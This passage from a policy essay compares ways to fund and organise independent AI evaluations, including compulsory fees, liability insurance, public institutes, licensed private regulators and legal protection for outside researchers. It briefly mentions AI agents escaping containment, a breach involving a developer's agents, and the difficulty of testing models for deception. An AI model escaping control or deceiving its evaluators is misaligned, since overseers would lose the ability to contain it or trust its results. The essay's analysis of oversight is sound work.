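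If the administrator assigns work without regard to past verdicts, a and b are equal, and a false pass gains the evaluator nothing even when nobody could expose it. Kalkar and colleagues would also ban extra pay for finding more faults, because such pay would reward exaggeration. A protected reserve would fund a second team to repeat doubtful evaluations, which raises q. Neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto this. Developers would still have some influence because they control access, so an arbitration authority would rule on what they must hand over.

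Lawmakers and standards bodies would set the rules, but the administrator would still have a large say in what gets tested, because it would write the invitations and divide the budget. If the law covers both biological weapons and hiring software, for example, an administrator that pays for twenty weeks of testing on weapons and two days on hiring has ranked the two harms, whatever lawmakers intended.

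Companies that can no longer choose their evaluators have a stronger motive to influence whoever does. Kalkar and colleagues borrow much of their plan from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of American public companies and is funded by compulsory fees from those companies. In 2018, prosecutors charged former board employees, some of whom had moved to the accounting firm KPMG, with leaking to the firm which of its audits the board planned to inspect. An auditor with that information can take more care on those audits than on the rest.

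The proposal would protect against capture by keeping the roles apart. Neither companies nor evaluators would help govern the fund, and a publicly accountable body would approve its budget. The administrator would not see the findings, so it could not reward evaluators for favourable ones. The Health Effects Institute, another of Kalkar and colleagues' precedents, suggests that such rules can work. It takes money from both carmakers and the US Environmental Protection Agency, and keeps its funders away from the scientists who review its projects. In 2000, its researchers re-analysed two studies that linked fine-particle pollution to early deaths and largely confirmed their findings, which industry had disputed. Gujarat's random draw of auditors would be even harder to influence, though a specialised AI test might have only two or three qualified teams to draw from.

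The fees need to be compulsory. An earlier plan in Tech Policy Press proposed voluntary contributions of about 0.05% of each company's investment in general-purpose AI, or $10 million to $50 million for each of the largest companies. A company that disliked the reports could stop contributing, so the fund would have the same reason to please AI companies that individual evaluators have now.

### Insurers with their own money at stake

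In AI Frontiers, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that insurers should do the verifying. A law would require frontier developers to carry liability insurance up to a set amount. Before selling a policy, an insurer would assess the developer's models, using its own specialists or a hired evaluator, and set a premium to match the risk. The insurer could refuse cover until the developer fixed a weakness, and would reassess after a big change such as a new training run. If the developer became liable for harm, the insurer would pay.

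This raises P and makes the loss depend on harm instead of on being found out. An auditor that gives a false pass loses money only if somebody finds out, whereas an insurer loses money when a claim succeeds, even if nobody learns that its assessment was careless. Suppose a fault raises the yearly chance of a $500 million claim from 1% to 3%. An insurer that misses the fault undercharges by $10 million a year. It will therefore want evaluators who find such faults, and an evaluator working for an insurer can expect more work after reporting a real one.

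An insurer tests for losses it might have to pay for. It will want to know how often a chatbot gives customers wrong prices, because somebody can sue over that. It has no reason to test whether a chatbot gradually makes pupils worse at thinking for themselves, because nobody is likely to win damages. Legislators and judges would therefore indirectly influence what insurers test for by deciding which harms developers must pay for. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, adds that insurers have priced recognised dangers fairly well but have failed badly on dangers they had not thought of.

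Cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, describe insurers who relied on long questionnaires that did not measure how well a company had set up its defences. The insurers based most premiums on revenue and industry, so investing in security often did not lower a company's premium. A surge of ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised them, and they doubled or tripled many premiums. Some insurers also reduced their customers' liability without reducing the harm. Lawyers they supplied sometimes kept investigators from recording which safeguards had been missing, because a victim could have used the record in court.

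Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that cyber insurers have since learned to scan customers' systems continuously, and that evaluators can cheaply attack an AI system to see how it fails, which nobody could do with a nuclear reactor. Even without such tests, nuclear insurers in the 1970s estimated one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, when the latest government report estimated one per 20,000. Trout considers the insurers' figure correct to within an order of magnitude. He now works for a company that sells AI insurance, though he did the research before joining. The nuclear case is good evidence that having money at stake can improve an estimate. The profits of cyber insurers, which he also cites, are weaker evidence, because an insurer can profit from high premiums without making anyone safer.

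Insurers have so far been reluctant to cover AI risk. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies. The specialist policies that cover AI pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. Trout expects that insurers won't voluntarily cover catastrophes for much more than $500 million.

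Weil and Trout disagree about how to handle these largest risks. Weil would insure the harms that private capital can pay for and use other tools for larger ones, including a rule that all frontier developers share the cost of a catastrophe that one of them causes. He also expects the same precautions to help prevent both kinds of harm, since better containment of agents would have prevented the Hugging Face breach and might prevent something worse. That seems right for agents that escape control, but containment would not stop a customer from asking a chatbot how to grow a virus.

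Trout would instead require a few frontier developers to carry at least $2 billion of insurance against catastrophic risks. Legislators would name the risks, and so would again choose the target properties. Trout would bar developers from insuring themselves through subsidiaries and encourage them to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. Members would have a reason to watch each other, because each would help pay for the others' accidents. But the developers would then jointly own their evaluator, and they might all prefer undemanding tests. Trout argues that no single member could control the board. He also wants developers to be liable even without proof of negligence, so that members could not reduce their bills by keeping industry standards low.

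Insurers may still have too little money at stake. If the chance of an AI-assisted epidemic is 1 in 10,000 a year, a $2 billion policy costs the insurer $200,000 a year on average, which would not pay for much biological testing. Trout argues that insurers respond to the threat of ruin as well as to average losses, partly because regulators intervene when an insurer's capital runs low.

### Testing by public bodies

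Governments can also employ the testers themselves. British taxpayers pay the staff of AISI, who design tests, negotiate access to unreleased models, and report to ministers and often to the public. AISI loses no fees if a developer dislikes its report, so V shrinks to the value of future access. That value can still be considerable where developers grant access voluntarily. The European Commission, however, has the legal power to evaluate general-purpose models. A public body with such a power need not rely on voluntary access, so it has little financial reason to be lenient.

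Ministers and officials choose what a public body tests. In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. An elected government has a better claim to make these choices than a company or charity. But a new minister can suddenly change the agenda, even though researchers may need years to develop a good test for bias.

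Governments can also keep their criteria secret. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that the White House would not disclose the criteria, the companies covered or the "trusted partners" involved in its framework for evaluating frontier models. Outsiders then cannot tell whether officials went easy on a favoured company. Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing questions about weapons would help people who want to build them, but that hardly justifies hiding which companies the framework covers.

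Low pay is a separate problem, because AI companies offer salaries that civil service rules seldom allow. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* recommends giving an expanded CAISI special hiring powers and competitive salaries. Its *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* instead recommends a federally funded research centre, which works for the government but can recruit from the same pools as industry. Kalkar and colleagues similarly suggest that the body overseeing private evaluators might need to sit outside government, away from salary caps and political shifts. Defenders of public testing can also point to AISI, which has hired researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. AISI's simulated company network was hard enough to distinguish GPT-6 Astra from its predecessor, so a public body can build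 useful tests of the most capable models.

### Competing private regulators

*Regulatory Markets*, by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposes a market of private regulators. The government would set outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators whose methods could achieve them. Developers would have to buy oversight from a licensed regulator of their choice, and the government would withdraw the licence of any regulator that fell short. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and could update them faster than a legislature could amend a law.

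A licence raises P, because a regulator that loses it loses every client. Suppose a false pass would cost a regulator $20 million if exposed, a client's next contract is worth $2 million, and the chance of being rehired is 90% after a pass and 50% after a fail. Honesty then pays if the chance of exposure is at least 4%. But if competition lets developers leave strict regulators, and the chance of being rehired after a fail drops to 10%, the required chance of exposure doubles to 8%. The licence therefore has to raise P enough to offset the effect of competition, which the scheme depends on.

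In *Both eyes open*, Bova and colleagues (2024) used evolutionary game theory to model companies and auditors that gradually copy whichever strategies earn more. They found that if the government pays auditors mainly for catching unsafe behaviour, this can stop a market for good audits from forming. An excellent auditor that deters developers from unsafe behaviour has nothing left to catch and earns nothing, so it stops investing in better methods. Bova and colleagues assume that the government cannot tell good audits from poor ones. They recommend rewarding auditors by default, and withholding the reward only when there is evidence that an auditor missed unsafe behaviour it should have detected. Someone must still discover some of the misses, so a regulator's re-checks remain necessary.

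Fathom campaigns for a voluntary form of this idea. According to Fathom, the state would set broad outcomes after hearing from the public, and verifiers would write the technical criteria. Developers would choose among the verifiers. If a state asked for systems that are safe for children, for instance, a developer could pick a verifier that tested for obscene language over one that tested whether children became dependent on the chatbot. Dean Ball, a policy writer, proposed also protecting certified developers from lawsuits over customers' misuse, as the forum post *Liability for misuse of models* explains. Like the shield in SB 813's early drafts, that would give developers more reason to look for a lenient regulator.

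Weil objects that competition would drive standards down, as it did among credit rating agencies, and that the government could stop this only if it had the expertise that private regulators were meant to supply. Supporters often point to Underwriters Laboratories, a private company that tests electrical products and has kept a good reputation for over a century even though manufacturers pay it. Weil replies that fire insurers backed it at the start, and that people who buy a toaster want one that won't burn their own house down. Much of the risk from AI, however, falls on people who never bought the product.

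Fathom accepts part of this, arguing in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* that private governance soon reaches its limits without a state behind it. Supporters could also say that officials can compare results without understanding every test. If models approved by one regulator cause 12 serious incidents a year and similar models approved by another cause three, an agency can see which regulator to investigate. This works for frequent harms such as leaked data but not for catastrophes, because the agency would be waiting for the event it was supposed to prevent.

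### Legal protection for uninvited researchers

Anyone can test a released chatbot, but researchers who try to break its safeguards may violate the company's terms of use and risk losing their accounts or being sued. Many researchers keep quiet about flaws, or tell only one company about a flaw that affects several. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, attributes this to a lack of legal protection and of any system for distributing reports.

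In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour, in which a company would promise not to sue researchers who tested its systems in good faith and followed agreed rules, such as protecting users' privacy and giving the company time to fix a flaw before publication. The company would also promise not to close their accounts over this testing, or would let an independent party review any closure. Software companies already make similar promises to people who report security holes. A shared reporting system could pass a flaw on to every company whose model might have it.

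Uninvited researchers do not need the developer to hire them again, so (a − b) × V is close to zero for them. They also raise q for other evaluators, since a false pass is more likely to be exposed when hundreds of people can legally test the same model. They have an incentive to exaggerate, because alarming results attract more attention than reassuring ones, but other researchers can usually repeat the test, which limits the damage.

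These researchers choose which properties to test, so they may look for harms that companies and governments neglect. Students at a university in Nairobi might examine how well a model gives medical advice in Swahili, which OpenAI's embedded assessors are unlikely to prioritize. But nobody is responsible for making sure these researchers cover everything important, and they tend to study what is cheap to test and easy to publish.

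The main objection to relying on outsiders is that they see only the released product. They could not have read the logs of OpenAI's agents before the Hugging Face breach, even with a promise that they would not be sued. Defenders can answer that many harms occur in released products, where outsiders may notice them first. A law can also give outsiders deeper access. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, approved researchers can obtain data from the largest online platforms if they show that their request is necessary and proportionate, and a platform that objects must propose an alternative. Researchers have no similar right to data from a developer's training runs.

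### Comparing and combining the designs

| Design | Effect on the honesty condition | Who chooses the target property | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory fund | Makes a and b equal, raises q | Lawmakers, standards bodies and the administrator | Companies may capture the administrator |
| Mandatory insurance | Raises P and ties it to harm | Insurers, guided by liability law | Some losses are too rare or too large |
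| Public testing body | Cuts V to the value of access | Ministers and officials | Low pay and political pressure |
| Competing private regulators | Raises P, but may lower b | The state in outline, regulators in detail | Developers may choose the most lenient |
| Protected outsiders | Cuts V to almost nothing, raises q for others | The researchers | Little access |

Some of these arrangements would work better together. CSIS wants governments to license independent verifiers partly because insurers can't see how their customers use AI, and verifiers' reports would give them a basis for setting prices. A public body could also negotiate access for private evaluators, making it harder for developers to punish any of them for a harsh report. But combining insurance with certification that protects developers from lawsuits would do harm, because insurers would face fewer claims and have less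 reason to be careful.

### Who should build which tests

Whoever builds a test decides much of what it measures. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, compares four ways to get a test built. Government staff can build it alone or with contractors, a funder such as a government or foundation can give grants to independent groups, or AI companies can build it themselves.

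A decision-maker would first ask which of these groups can build the test. That depends on their expertise in the risk and the testing method, their money, whether the work needs classified information, and how much access to the model the builders need. The decision-maker would then consider which of the capable groups could build it fastest and whose interests align with preventing the harm. Those interests matter more when the harm is more serious. A builder with a conflict of interest is more acceptable if a public body could tell whether the finished test works.

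Three examples show the results:

- Can a model give detailed instructions for an advanced bioweapon, even under attack by testers with nearly full access to its internals? This may need classified information, so government staff should build the test.
- Does a model help novices make a biological weapon by explaining public information? Researchers can compare people who work with and without the model, which needs neither secrets nor deep access. Governments should fund several independent groups, and might also require companies to build tests that others can check.
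- Can a model help with hacking, judging only from its answers to prompts? The same arrangement would suit this one.

The authors include staff of Apollo Research, SecureBio and AISI, who stand to gain from grants and public testing, though their reasoning does not depend on that interest. A bigger limitation is that the criteria apply only after someone has named a risk, and all three examples concern weapons or hacking. The criteria could also apply to a test for bias in hiring software. Such a test would need no classified information, and others could check the result if employers shared their records, so a grant-funded group could build it, perhaps with lawyers and former applicants.

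The criteria can also conflict. The developer can often build a test fastest because it knows the model best, but it also has the most to gain from an easy test. This conflict of interest matters less for a set of biology questions, which outside experts can read and criticise. Building a test for deception requires deep access to the model, and outsiders would struggle to tell a weak test from a strong one. On these criteria, a public body or a group it funds should build the deception test, though much of the work would have to be done inside the company.
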